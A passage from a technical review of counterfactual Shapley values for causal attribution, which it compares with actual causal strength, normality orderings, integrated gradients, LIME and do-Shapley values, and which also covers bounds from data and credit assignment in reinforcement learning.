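Lee and colleagues illustrate normality with the fire that needs both lightning and oxygen. They conclude that lightning is a much better cause than oxygen, but they don't calculate scores. Suppose lightning has a probability of 0.01, oxygen has a probability of 0.99, and the two are independent.

By the same reasoning as for lightning and dryness, a factor with probability p, whose partner has probability q, scores

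(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q)/2 = (1 − p)(1 + q)/2.

Lightning scores 0.99 × 1.99/2, or about 0.985. Oxygen scores 0.01 × 1.01/2, or about 0.005, although the fire needed it just as much.

Icard and colleagues imagine the reverse situation, in which people strike matches all the time but a fire starts only on the rare occasions when oxygen is present. They expect people to be more inclined to call oxygen a cause there. If we swap the two probabilities, the scores also swap, and oxygen gets 0.985.

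The counterfactual Shapley value produces these results, but the normality requirement alone does not guarantee them. The requirement compares one factor across two models, whereas explaining a fire means choosing between two factors in one model. If we multiplied every score for oxygen by 1,000 and left the other scores alone, oxygen would get about 5 and lightning would still get 0.985. This absurd rule satisfies the normality requirement because oxygen's score still rises whenever oxygen becomes rarer. Ruling it out would require a further condition, for example that two factors with the same role in the equations can differ in score only because their probabilities differ.

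### Actual causal strength

Icard and colleagues designed their measure, actual causal strength, to match people's judgments. For a yes-or-no cause,

strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency.

We measure a cause's necessity by removing it, leaving the other factor as it was, and checking whether the effect disappears. We measure its sufficiency by keeping the cause, drawing the other factor again at random, and calculating the probability of the effect.

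When the effect needs both factors, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is (1 − p) + pq. When either factor is enough and both are present, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p. The counterfactual Shapley value in that case is (1 − p)(1 − q)/2, as in the rain and sprinkler example.

The table compares the two measures for an event with one rare factor, of probability 0.1, and one common factor, of probability 0.9.

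| | Actual causal strength | Counterfactual Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: rare factor | 0.99 | 0.855 |
| Both needed: common factor | 0.19 | 0.055 |
| Either enough: rare factor | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Either enough: common factor | 0.9 | 0.045 |

The measures rank the two factors in the same order when both are needed. When either is enough, actual causal strength is much higher for the common factor, while the Shapley values are equal.

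Actual causal strength correctly predicts the direction of people's judgments, but not necessarily the size. If a factor's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when either of two factors is enough to cause the event, its strength falls by eight ninths. In the experiments, the average rating fell by less than one point on a seven-point scale. Icard and colleagues claim only that their measure predicts the pattern, and they have specified it fully only for simple arrangements like these. They leave open which variables to hold fixed when checking necessity in a larger model.

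Much depends on how the two terms are combined. In a recent adaptation, *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to watch a character search boxes for keys and then rank statements about what the character believed. The researchers scored each belief by its necessity and sufficiency for the character's moves, using the same two weights but multiplying the terms instead of adding them. When either of two causes is enough on its own, neither is necessary, so multiplying gives both a score of zero.

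The scores of Ying and colleagues correlated closely with people's rankings (0.81), even though their formula does not always give the rarest cause the most credit. With the exponents they fitted for the causal score alone, a belief that is fully necessary and sufficient scores highest when its prior probability is about 0.86. One of those exponents lies at the upper limit of the range they searched, so the exact figure is unreliable.

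### Changing the other factor

The board game is a further test, because we can calculate both measures for the fair coin when the dice have a 35 in 36 chance of success and when they have a 1 in 36 chance.

| | Dice likely to succeed | Dice unlikely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed: strength of the coin | 0.986 | 0.514 |
| Both needed: Shapley value of the coin | 0.493 | 0.257 |
| Either enough: strength of the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
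| Either enough: Shapley value of the coin | 0.007 | 0.243 |

When Alex needed both the coin and the dice to succeed, people gave the coin less credit if the dice were unlikely to succeed. The coin's strength and Shapley value also fall by nearly half in that case. When either was enough, people rated the coin about the same even if the dice were unlikely to succeed. The coin's strength does not change at all, but its Shapley value becomes 35 times as large.

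Icard and colleagues had already found this fault in an older measure, which subtracts the usual probability of the effect from its probability given the cause. When either factor alone is enough to produce the effect, that difference is twice the counterfactual Shapley value, so the two measures rise and fall together.

The size of the change in the Shapley value is also a problem when both factors are needed. If one factor's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its actual causal strength rises by only 0.08 when the other factor is common (0.9), but by 0.72 when the other factor is rare (0.1). Its Shapley value rises more when the other factor is common (0.76) than when it is rare (0.44). The interaction between norm violations that Gill and colleagues set out to test, and for which they later found strong evidence, supports actual causal strength. Normality requires only that the score rise,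 so the result counts against the Shapley value rather than the requirement.

### Description or standard

When either factor is enough, removing one can still lower the outcome, because the other might be absent. The intended requirement therefore applies, so a factor must score higher as it becomes rarer. Actual causal strength violates this requirement, because the factor's score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in the example. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Icard and colleagues draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definitions once we correct the direction of the inequalities.

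The conflict also arises with a single cause. If lightning always starts a fire and nothing else can, its necessity and sufficiency are both 1, so its strength is also 1 however often lightning strikes. Under the requirement, though, its score must be higher where lightning is rarer. The experiments on pairs of causes don't show which measure people would follow here.

One response is that the requirement misdescribes how people judge causes, because their preference for abnormal causes can reverse. A weaker rule could cover only factors that were certainly necessary, given the evidence, and require only that a rarer factor score no lower than a more common one. Both measures would satisfy this rule in the examples above, and so would people's average ratings.

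The other response is that the requirement is a standard for good explanations, regardless of which ones people prefer. If so, the experiments do not refute it, but Kahneman's observations about people do not support it either, so it needs a separate justification. The best candidate is that a score should show how the case differs from a typical one, which would explain why oxygen scores so low.

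This justification works less well when either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome. If the factors have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the outcome occurs 91% of the time, so there is little difference to explain, and each factor scores 0.045. If the common factor becomes as rare as the other, the outcome occurs only 19% of the time, and each factor scores 0.405. The scores rise because the outcome is more surprising, but they remain equal, so they do not help anyone decide which factor to mention.

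Someone who wants to prevent the outcome also has good reason to follow the human pattern. Suppose that Suzy is in the office on 90% of mornings and Billy, independently, on 10%, and either one sets off the motion detector. Keeping Billy out would reduce the chance of an alarm only from 91% to 90%, while keeping Suzy out would reduce it to 10%. So even if both were there this morning, knowing about Suzy is more useful. The requirement is therefore defensible as a standard for measuring departures from the typical case, but a poor general rule for choosing which cause to cite.

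### Wrong but common

The requirement measures abnormality only by frequency. If the professor and the assistant in the pen story each take a pen with probability 0.9, their Shapley values are equal, at 0.095. In the version where only professors usually take pens, the professor takes one with probability 0.9 and the assistant with probability 0.1, which gives the professor a Shapley value of 0.055 and the assistant 0.855. People tended to name the professor as the cause in both versions.

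Icard and Knobe deal with this by reinterpreting an alternative's probability as how readily people imagine it, which depends partly on how often it happens and partly on whether it ought to happen. For example, if a police force almost never grants suspects their rights, we may still imagine the police granting those rights in a new case, because that is what they should have done. Icard and Knobe cite studies in which people asked to imagine an alternative tended to mention morally better possibilities as well as more frequent ones. Applied to the professor, this could mean giving "takes a pen" a probability of 0.1. With the assistant at 0.9, the professor would then score 0.855.

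Counterfactual Shapley values use the model's probabilities both to set the baseline and to infer unobserved factors from the evidence. This is a problem because moral norms can reasonably affect the baseline but not the inference. For example, an investigator who treats theft as improbable because it is wrong will tend to underestimate the probability that a theft occurred.

We can avoid this by keeping two sets of probabilities, one for inference and one for the baseline. Li and colleagues already let the researcher choose a separate baseline for the actions of a learning program. For the professor, the baseline could be what someone who follows the rules would do. But people with opposite moral views would choose different baselines and get different scores from the same facts. Someone would also have to decide how much wrongness counts as equal to a given amount of rarity.

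### Ranking situations by normality

Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock represent normality without numbers. They add an ordering of "worlds" to a causal model, where a world is one complete setting of the observed variables. The ordering ranks some worlds as at least as normal as others and leaves some pairs incomparable. It can reflect frequency, morality and proper functioning without converting them to a common scale.

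Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause requires a situation in which the cause is absent and the effect does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock call this a witness, and they rank causes by how normal their most normal witnesses are. In a stricter version, a factor is a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as what really happened. Lightning is a better cause of a fire than oxygen because its witness is an ordinary world with oxygen but no lightning or fire. The witness for oxygen is a world where lightning strikes and there is no oxygen, which is stranger than the fire itself. Similarly, the professor is a better cause than the assistant because the professor's witness is a world in which he obeys the rule.

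Halpern's *Actual Causality* has a chapter on normality and graded causation, which includes cases like the professor's and cases of "bogus prevention", such as the woman who takes an antidote when nobody has poisoned her. Under the 2005 definition, the witness for the antidote is a world in which someone poisons her, she takes no antidote, and she dies. This world is less normal than what happened, so the stricter version does not count the antidote as a cause. The case of the two soldiers has the same structure, but the witness for each shot is a world in which nobody shoots. On most views, this world is at least as normal as what happened, so each shot remains a cause.

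A normality ordering cannot show how much better one cause is than another, and it cannot rank causes whose witnesses cannot be compared. It can also be very long, because it covers every combination of values. Halpern includes a section on representing it compactly.

The ordering, as described, also doesn't explain why people give a rule-breaker less credit when either person could have set off the motion detector. The detector stays silent only if both Billy and Suzy are absent, so the same world is the witness for both of them and they tie, as they do under the counterfactual Shapley value. Icard and colleagues suggest that later research could examine whether an account based on Halpern and Hitchcock's framework can explain the effect.

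## Which methods meet the criteria

Lee and colleagues apply their three requirements to seven groups of methods. Only their own counterfactual Shapley values pass all three.

| Method | Admissibility | Explanatory power | Normality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | no | no |
| LIME | yes | no | no |
| SHAP and asymmetric Shapley values | no | yes* | yes* |
| Interventional Shapley values | no | yes* | yes* |
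| Explanations based on actual causation | yes | yes | no |
| Probabilities of necessity, of sufficiency, and of both | yes | no | no |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | yes | yes | yes |

The paper never explains what the asterisks mean, and it argues for only some of the entries. Several entries are wrong or hold only for one way of applying the method.

### Integrated gradients and LIME

Both of these methods start from a function rather than a causal model, so we can't judge them until we know where the function came from. Suppose analysts train a network to predict ice-cream profits from sales and shark attacks. Sales and shark attacks always rise and fall together, so a network that relies equally on both makes perfect predictions. With "low" as the baseline for both, integrated gradients gives shark attacks a score of ½. That score is correct about the network but inadmissible as an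 explanation of the profits. If the analysts instead use the true equation, in which profit depends only on sales, shark attacks score zero.

Even the true equation leaves out indirect causes. As Viswanathan and Zick (2021) explain in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, changing some features while holding the others constant measures only direct effects. The equation for a student's class result contains only her exam score, so both methods assign zero to sleep even if she missed a good result because she slept badly. This supports the "no" for explanatory power.

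Integrated gradients can also miss direct causes. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel in the input scores zero because it matches its baseline value, no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

The "yes" for admissibility is doubtful too, because integrated gradients moves features through values they may never have. Suppose a program computes A × (1 − A) × B, where A and B can only be 0 or 1. The output is always 0, so neither input can make a difference. But the formula is positive between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and integrated gradients assigns −1/6 to A and 1/6 to B.

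The table conflicts with the appendix on LIME. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues write that LIME gives Alice's sleep a non-zero score in the exam example because sleep is associated with the class result. That association is not enough by itself to produce a non-zero score. The class result equals the exam score, so an ordinary regression on sleep and the exam score gives sleep a coefficient of exactly zero.

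Sleep gets a nonzero coefficient only if the regression penalises large coefficients, as LIME's usually does. Because sleep and exam scores are correlated, the regression can keep its coefficients small by splitting the weight between them. With one moderate penalty, a regression fitted to the students in the example gives sleep a coefficient of 0.125 and the exam score 0.625. But if LIME varies sleep and exam scores independently when it makes its altered copies, sleep's coefficient is zero apart from sampling error. So either verdict on LIME can be right, depending on how it makes the copies.

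The conclusion that integrated gradients and LIME fail the normality criterion is easier to defend. Integrated gradients doesn't account for how common a value is. LIME's coefficients estimate the effect of changing a feature, but they don't give extra weight to rare values.

### Shapley values for populations

The shark attack, sleep and flu shot examples justify the "no" for admissibility in the two rows on population-based Shapley values. However, the interventional row combines methods that behave differently. When the event is a program's output and the candidates are all of its direct inputs, the version that Janzing and colleagues recommend gives exactly the counterfactual Shapley values, for the same reason that the two methods agreed on the forest fire. In that setting, their method therefore meets every criterion that the counterfactual method meets.

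The asterisks might mean that these methods have only the weak form of explanatory power, which allows exceptions in coincidental cases. Lee and colleagues give an example in which a trader buys a share instead of betting against it, the price rises, and she makes a profit. Prices are as likely to rise as to fall, and half of traders buy. Her choice mattered, because the opposite bet would have lost money. With the choice as the only candidate, its counterfactual score is ½. Its observational and interventional scores are zero, because buyers and sellers profit equally often. If prices rose on 51% of days, those two scores would be 0.01, so the zero is a coincidence of the kind the weak form allows.

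But if the asterisk means this, counterfactual Shapley values should have one too, since Lee and colleagues prove only the weak form for them. This reading also wouldn't explain the asterisks under normality.

The population-based methods can violate normality even without a coincidence. In a hypothetical case, 20% of patients recover only if they take a medicine, 40% recover only if they don't, and 40% never recover. One patient took it and recovered, so it must have helped her. Normality requires the medicine to score higher if fewer people take it.

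| Share of patients taking the medicine | Observational and interventional scores | Counterfactual score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| 10% | −0.18 | 0.90 |

The population-based scores move in the wrong direction because the medicine harms more people than it helps. The same happens with any treatment that does more harm than good on average, if who takes it is unrelated to how they would respond.

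### Probabilities of causation and actual causes

Among the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, only the probability of necessity is admissible, although the table labels the whole group admissible. For Alice's sleep, the probability of necessity is zero. The probability of sufficiency is ⅔ and the probability of necessity and sufficiency is ¼, but both numbers describe students other than Alice.

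The other two verdicts on this group are right. A score based on necessity gives both the rain and the sprinkler a score of zero. If lightning always starts a fire and nothing else can, its probability of necessity is 1 no matter how often it strikes.

The row on actual causation covers Halpern and Pearl's account of explanation, among others. The row's "yes" for explanatory power conflicts with Lee and colleagues' definition of that requirement. Billy's throw at the bottle is not an actual cause of the shattering, but explanatory power requires a non-zero score for it. The conflict arises no matter how often either child throws, so it remains under the weak form.

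The "yes" for admissibility depends on which candidate causes are listed. If Suzy's throw is the only candidate, changing it cannot save the bottle, because Billy's rock would hit it instead. Her throw must therefore score zero to satisfy admissibility, even though Halpern's definition correctly counts it as a cause.

To compare these accounts with scoring methods, we need to turn verdicts about causes into numbers. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) grade an explanation by two probabilities. The first is the probability that the factor was at least part of an actual cause, given that the factor and the event both occurred. The second is the probability that setting the factor to its value would produce the event. If we don't know who threw, Suzy's throw gets (1, 1). If she throws half the time, independently of Billy, then Billy's throw gets (½, 1).

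Neither Billy's grade nor Suzy's depends on how often he or she throws, so the "no" for normality is right for this version. Frequency still causes a practical problem, which Chockler and Halpern illustrate with a program that looks for brain tumours in scans. Almost all scans in the general population show no tumour, so a single pixel can score highly as an explanation of "no tumour". They propose calculating the probabilities over patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and accepting only explanations with both probabilities very close to 1.

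Other accounts of actual causation include normality from the start. Halpern and Hitchcock rank causes by the normality of their witnesses but don't assign numbers. Icard and colleagues' measure is numerical, but it violates the requirement when either of two causes is enough on its own. The table's "no" therefore doesn't hold for every account of actual causation.

### Other weights pass too

Even if every "no" in the table were right, the three requirements would not single out counterfactual Shapley values, because the proofs in Lee and colleagues' appendix don't depend on weighting every order of the candidates equally. If a factor adds nothing in any order, its weighted average is zero whatever the weights are. Making a cause rarer pushes its contributions in the same direction in every order. Explanatory power requires only that every order have a positive weight.

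For the forest fire, this leaves a wide range of scores.

| Weight on the order with lightning first | Lightning | Dryness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.517 | 0.428 |
| 50% (Shapley) | 0.705 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 0.893 | 0.052 |

All three rows pass the three tests, and each adds up to 0.945. A weight of zero would be a problem because if we always replaced rain before the sprinkler, rain would get no credit for the wet grass.

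One reason to use equal weights is symmetry, meaning that the names of the factors should not affect their scores. This is open to dispute, since Frye and colleagues think that causal order is a good reason to favour some orders over others. More than one rule also satisfies symmetry. The Banzhaf index, which Viswanathan and Zick discuss in their appendix, averages a factor's contributions over all groups of the other factors, with the same weight for each group. It agrees with the Shapley value for two candidates but can differ for three or more. For Alice's loan, with "fails a check" as a third candidate, the scores are as follows.

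| | Gender | Credit | Fails a check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| Banzhaf | 0.188 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.313 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf rules satisfy the same axioms except the one requiring scores to add up to the effect of changing all the factors together. That effect is 0.25 here, which the Shapley values add up to and the Banzhaf scores exceed. So the case for Shapley weights depends on wanting scores that divide a fixed total.

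Lee and colleagues prove that their scores add up to a fixed total, but they do not make this a requirement. The property is convenient because readers can treat each score as a share. But people's causal ratings in the experiments don't add up to a fixed total, so the property needs a justification other than agreement with human judgment.

### Rival lists of axioms

Other researchers have started from different axioms and arrived at different methods. Jung and colleagues checked whether each of five measures of contribution accounts for causation, works when nobody can run the process that produces the outcome, and has axioms to justify it. Only their own measure, do-Shapley values, met all three criteria. Elias Bareinboim worked on both that paper and the 2025 report, in which do-Shapley values fail admissibility.

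No method can satisfy both sets of axioms, which define "makes no difference" differently. Jung and colleagues require a zero score if setting the factor never changes the probabilities of the outcome. The trader's choice must then score zero, because buying and selling are equally likely to make a profit, but the strong form of explanatory power requires a non-zero score. Conversely, admissibility requires a zero score for the flu shot, but the axioms of Jung and colleagues require −0.81, because the scores must add up to the shot's average effect compared with the population.

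Viswanathan and Zick start from Halpern and Pearl's work and explain yes-or-no decisions. For them, a minimal cause is a set of features that someone could feasibly change to reverse the decision, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. They propose three scores, each of which is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms:

- The responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal cause that contains the feature.
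- The Holler–Packel index counts the minimal causes that contain the feature.
- The Deegan–Packel index also counts them, but a minimal cause with k features adds only 1/k.

(The last two also divide the result by 2<sup>n−1</sup>, where n is the number of features.)

Viswanathan and Zick prove that no rule with a fixed total score can satisfy their other axioms for the last two indices. Suppose an applicant can get a loan only by raising both her income and her savings. If scores must add up to 1, symmetry gives each feature ½. Now suppose that finding a guarantor and offering collateral together would also work. The minimal causes containing income and savings are the same as before, so the axioms require those two scores to stay the same. By the same reasoning, the guarantor and the collateral must also get ½ each, which brings the total to 2. The Shapley value keeps the total at 1 by lowering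 the first two scores when a new route appears.

Viswanathan and Zick's indices also have problems. They point out that, before scaling, the Deegan–Packel index gives a score of 1 to a feature that can reverse a decision alone, but 1.5 to a feature that can do so only when paired with one of three other features.

All three indices are admissible, because a feature that cannot make a difference belongs to no minimal cause. But they can fail explanatory power. For example, a plant is watered and fertilised, and the fertiliser would burn its roots in dry soil. Removing the water kills the plant unless the fertiliser is removed too. The fertiliser is therefore a possible cause but belongs to no minimal cause, so it scores zero. Viswanathan and Zick defend minimality by arguing that people are unlikely to change more than they need to.

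The indices also don't satisfy normality, because they don't use probabilities. Instead, they consider only feasible alternatives, which excludes changes such as adding a billion dollars to an applicant's bank balance. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change may find this more useful than a comparison with typical applicants, though someone studying why this applicant did worse than others may prefer the comparison.

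### Coloured digits

Lee and colleagues compared the observational, interventional and counterfactual Shapley values on two sets of images. The first set contained the coloured digits, in which hue is closely related to the digit and every zero is white. They trained a standard classifier on these images and another that first converted each image to greyscale. To check that the two classifiers used colour differently, they tested both on 60,000 generated images with the usual hues and on 60,000 with every hue moved halfway round the colour wheel.

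| Classifier | Accuracy with usual hues | Accuracy with shifted hues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 0.181 |
| Greyscale | 0.994 | 0.994 |

The observational method gave both classifiers the same scores because it depends only on how their answers vary with hue and digit in the usual images, where both are nearly always right. The interventional and counterfactual methods both gave hue a score of zero for the greyscale classifier. For the standard classifier, only the counterfactual method gave hue a score of zero on the white digits.

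### Smiles and open mouths

In the second set, the classifiers predicted whether a celebrity's mouth was open in a photograph. In the model behind the images, half of the people smile. For 90% of people, the mouth is open exactly when they smile. It is always open for 5% and always closed for the other 5%. One classifier was trained on the ordinary data and the other on data reweighted to remove the association between smiling and an open mouth.

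Lee and colleagues first examined a photograph of the actor Ryan Gosling smiling with his mouth closed. In the model, his mouth would have been closed whether or not he smiled. They therefore expected smiling to score zero for the reweighted classifier and above zero for the ordinary one, which could use the smile as a clue. Counterfactual Shapley values matched this expectation. The other two methods gave smiling a positive score for both classifiers.

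They then took 20 images from each of the four combinations of smiling or not and mouth open or closed. For each image, they tested whether the score for smiling was positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero at the 5% significance level. The observational and interventional methods generally gave similar patterns of signs for the two classifiers. The counterfactual method gave clearly different patterns for the two classifiers (p < 0.001) on images of people who smiled with closed mouths or had open mouths without smiling, the cases in which smiling makes no difference to the mouth.

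Lee and colleagues describe these results as matching human intuition, but they tested no participants. The intuitions are ones they wrote for two fictional engineers, Alice and Bob. These intuitions follow from the same causal models they used to define the correct scores, and the proof of admissibility already guarantees a score of zero wherever a factor could not have mattered under the model. The experiments therefore show that the calculations can distinguish these classifiers, but they provide no evidence about which explanations people prefer. The experiments also did not include LIME, integrated gradients or any account of actual causation.

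## Getting the scores from data

So far, we have calculated every score from a causal model with known equations. Investigators usually don't have those equations. They have records of what happened in many cases, and perhaps the results of an experiment. A scoring method can then meet all three requirements and still give no number, because the score depends on counterfactuals, and nobody observes what would have happened to the same forest or patient under other conditions.

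### The impossibility theorem

Lee and colleagues prove that records alone say almost nothing about counterfactual Shapley values. Their theorem has these conditions:

- every variable takes only two values;
- every combination of values sometimes occurs;
- the investigator knows how common each combination is, but has no experiments;
- the investigator assumes no causal diagram, meaning a chart of which variables may influence which.

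The data give no information about any candidate's score. The proof is a pair of models that fit the same data, one with the highest possible score and one with the lowest.

Suppose half of patients take a drug and, independently, half exercise. One patient did both and recovered. In the first model, everyone who took the drug and recovered would have stayed ill without it, whether or not they exercised. Replacing this patient's drug status with a baseline patient's therefore changes the outcome whenever the baseline patient didn't take the drug. That happens half the time, so the drug scores 0.5.

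In the second model, patients like this one recover if they exercise, and otherwise recover only without the drug. Removing the drug first changes nothing. If we remove the exercise first, the patient stays ill until we also remove the drug, so the drug seems to have hindered her recovery. This happens in one of the two orders and for a quarter of baseline patients, so the drug scores −0.125.

Both models can match the records because a model can assign hidden patient types separately to each group. Whatever the recovery rate among people who took the drug and exercised, some mixture of types produces it, and the records never show how those people would have done otherwise. (The second model needs a small repair. As printed, it makes the outcome certain whenever every factor is present, which contradicts most data. Assigning the probabilities to different types fixes this.)

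The data show how common the drug is, which limits its score to at most 0.5 in the example, so "no information" is slightly too strong. With a single candidate that was present when the event happened, the score must lie between zero and the probability that the candidate is absent. The data can't narrow this range any further.

### A decision that always matters or never does

Experiments don't solve the problem either. Suppose an analyst knows that the trader in the earlier example bought a share instead of betting against it and made a profit, but doesn't know what the price did. The table shows two models in which the four rows are equally likely.

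| Decision | Price | Profit in first model | Profit in second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | rises | yes | yes |
| buy | falls | no | no |
| bet against | rises | no | yes |
| bet against | falls | yes | no |

In the first model, the opposite decision would always have reversed the result. In the second, the decision never matters. Lee and colleagues compare it to an unrelated coin flip. Yet in both models, half of the buyers and half of those who bet against the share make a profit. An experiment that assigned decisions at random would give the same percentages.

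The observational and interventional scores are still 0 in both models. With the decision as the only candidate, the counterfactual score is ½ in the first model, as before, but 0 in the second.

Lee and colleagues' version also has an intermediate variable, which always equals the profit and which we can think of as whether the trader's position gained value. They give the decision a score of ½ there too, but if the intermediate variable is also a candidate, the score should be ¼. This is the average of the ½ the decision adds when we fix it first and the 0 it adds when we fix it second, since whether the position gained value already determines the profit.

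### Bounds from an experiment

Data can still narrow the range in less extreme cases. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published bounds on the probability of necessity, which Lee and colleagues use to bound the score of a single yes-or-no cause. Suppose there is no confounding, as in a well-run randomised experiment. Let p<sub>1</sub> be the rate of the outcome with the cause and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Then

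max(0, 1 − p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub>) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/p<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose the outcome occurs in 80% of people with the cause and 40% of people without it. Each person is one of four types, but the experiment doesn't determine how many there are of each. The table shows the two extreme possibilities for 100 people.

| When the outcome would occur | Cause necessary as rarely as possible | Cause necessary as often as possible |
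|---|---|---|
| With or without the cause | 40 | 20 |
| Only with the cause | 40 | 60 |
| Only without the cause | 0 | 20 |
| Never | 20 | 0 |

In both columns, 80 people would have the outcome with the cause and 40 would have it without it. Among the 80, the cause is necessary for either 40 or 60, so the probability of necessity is between 0.5 and 0.75. To get the score, we multiply this probability by the probability that the cause is absent in the population. If that is 0.9, the score is between 0.45 and 0.675.

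A larger experiment would estimate the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. The interventional score is a single number, 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.36. It lies below the whole range, so using it to estimate the counterfactual score would give too low a number.

More evidence about the case can narrow the bounds. If we know only that lightning struck a forest that burned, the rates of fire in the earlier model are 0.525 with lightning and 0.05 without, so lightning's probability of necessity is between 0.905 and 1. If we look only at dry forests, fire is certain with lightning and has probability 0.05 without it, so both bounds equal 0.95. In this case, we can determine the scores of 0.705 for lightning and 0.240 for dryness from data without confounding, because we learn nothing more about the hidden factors from a fire that was certain to happen.

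For Alice's flu shot, the bounds are useless because the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1, and the score anything from 0 to 0.9. One percent of people with the shot catch the flu, compared with 91% of people without it. But 9% of people would stay healthy without the shot, so everyone who catches the flu after the shot could belong to that 9% and have caught it because of the shot. The shot scores zero only because the model includes the assumption that flu shots never cause the flu. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of how vaccines work, not from the trial.

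### Assumptions that give a single number

*Conditional Counterfactual Causal Effect for Individual Attribution* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds an assumption of this kind, called monotonicity, which means that a cause never prevents the effect. Nobody then belongs to the third row of the table above, so only the first column is possible and the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

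Their measure is the average effect of one or more causes among cases that match the evidence. The evidence can include the outcome and even things that happened after it. For an event that occurred, and with every candidate observed, the formula for removing a set of causes is

1 − (probability of the event without those causes) / (probability of the event with them),

where both probabilities are for cases with the same observed values of the candidates. Ordinary records are enough to calculate this if there is no confounding among the candidates or between them and the outcome, and if the candidates also never prevent one another. Because the formula covers several causes at once, it can also supply the natural total effects needed for a counterfactual Shapley value when every candidate was present.

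Zhao and colleagues think monotonicity holds in most applications, such as determining whether an advertisement led to a purchase. They concede that it can fail, since moderate exercise improves health but excessive exercise damages it. An advertisement can also violate monotonicity by deterring customers who would otherwise have bought the product. The formula then understates how often the advertisement was necessary for the purchases that followed it.

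### Fitting two models to the same data

The formulas above cover simple cases. For larger problems, Lee and colleagues search for the bounds by computer. They use neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. The method extends earlier work by Xia, Pan and Bareinboim and has four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram, including any hidden common causes.
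2. Build two neural causal models that follow it.
3. Train both to reproduce the available data, which can include experiments.
4. While keeping that fit, adjust one model to make the score as low as possible and the other to make it as high as possible.

The two scores are the ends of the range. In the trader example, one model would approach the first profit column in the table and the other the second.

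Interventional scores need only one trained model if the data and the diagram together determine them. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a formula exists for calculating the answer to each interventional question from the data, any model that follows the diagram and matches the data exactly must give the right answers, even if its equations differ from the true ones. Using one model avoids deriving a separate formula for each question, which could mean more than a million formulas for a problem with 20 candidates.

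There is no such guarantee for counterfactual scores in general. A single model that fits the data perfectly might give the trader's decision a score of ½ or 0, depending on how its training happened to go.

If training stops before it finds the most extreme models, the range from two models will be too narrow and will make the score look more certain than it is. An incorrect diagram is worse, because the true score may lie outside the range.

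### Credit for a program's moves

In July 2026, Li and colleagues applied counterfactual Shapley values to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The candidates are the program's moves, and the event is its total reward. Here the investigator can run a simulator as often as needed.

They add a fourth requirement, causal effect scaling. If two models have the same baseline probabilities, and a factor's effect is at least as large in the first model in every case and larger in some, the factor must score higher in the first model. This excludes the rule that gives every possible cause a score of 1. But it does not favour weighting all orders of the candidates equally, because an average with any positive weights also rises when the effects do.

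Li and colleagues illustrate the requirement with their game of skill and luck, in which the first move chooses the branch. On the skill branch, the right last move gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward. Li and colleagues expect the first move to get more credit on the skill branch than on the luck branch.

We can check this with a two-move version, assuming the program and the baseline both move at random and the coin changes only if the branch changes.

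| What happened | First move | Last move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, win | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Luck branch, win | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Luck branch, loss | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The last move correctly gets zero credit on the luck branch. The first move's credit averages zero there, less than the 0.125 it gets for a win by skill. Only this average separates skill from luck, because the first move gets 0.25 for a lucky win, twice its credit for a win by skill. The higher score makes sense for a single case, since a program that chose the luck branch and won might well have lost on the other branch.

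### Replaying an episode

To estimate the scores, Li and colleagues record an episode, choose some of its moves at random to replace, and replay it:

- For a move on the replacement list, the simulator draws a new move from the baseline policy, which is a rule for choosing moves.
- For any other move, it reuses the recorded move if the replay is in the same state as the recording. Otherwise, it draws a move from the program's own policy.
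- If the state and the move both match the recording, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, it draws new ones.

The recorded reward minus the replayed reward estimates the natural total effect of the replaced moves. Each replay contributes to the estimates for every move in the episode, so the moves don't need separate sets of replays. The procedure samples sets containing very few or nearly all of the moves more often, because those sets have the greatest weight in the Shapley formula.

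During training, the baseline is the program's own current policy. Suppose a program on the skill branch has learned to make the right last move 90% of the time. Replacing that move now lowers the result by only 0.1 on average, compared with 0.5 when the program moved at random. A good move therefore gets less credit as the program learns to make it reliably. This is useful for deciding what to practise next, but a fixed baseline, such as random play, is better for finding out which moves won the game.

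The benchmarks test whether these credits help programs learn. In the simplest one, the program makes 100 moves, only the first of which matters, and every reward includes a lot of random noise. Across 1,000 runs, the new method always learned the right move. Two standard methods, REINFORCE and PPO, succeeded in about 58% and 5% of runs.

On a 100-move version of the skill-or-luck game, several existing methods matched or beat the new one when there was no noise. With moderate noise, the new method did better than all ten others. It needed at most a quarter as many episodes, although each episode took twice as many steps because of the replay.

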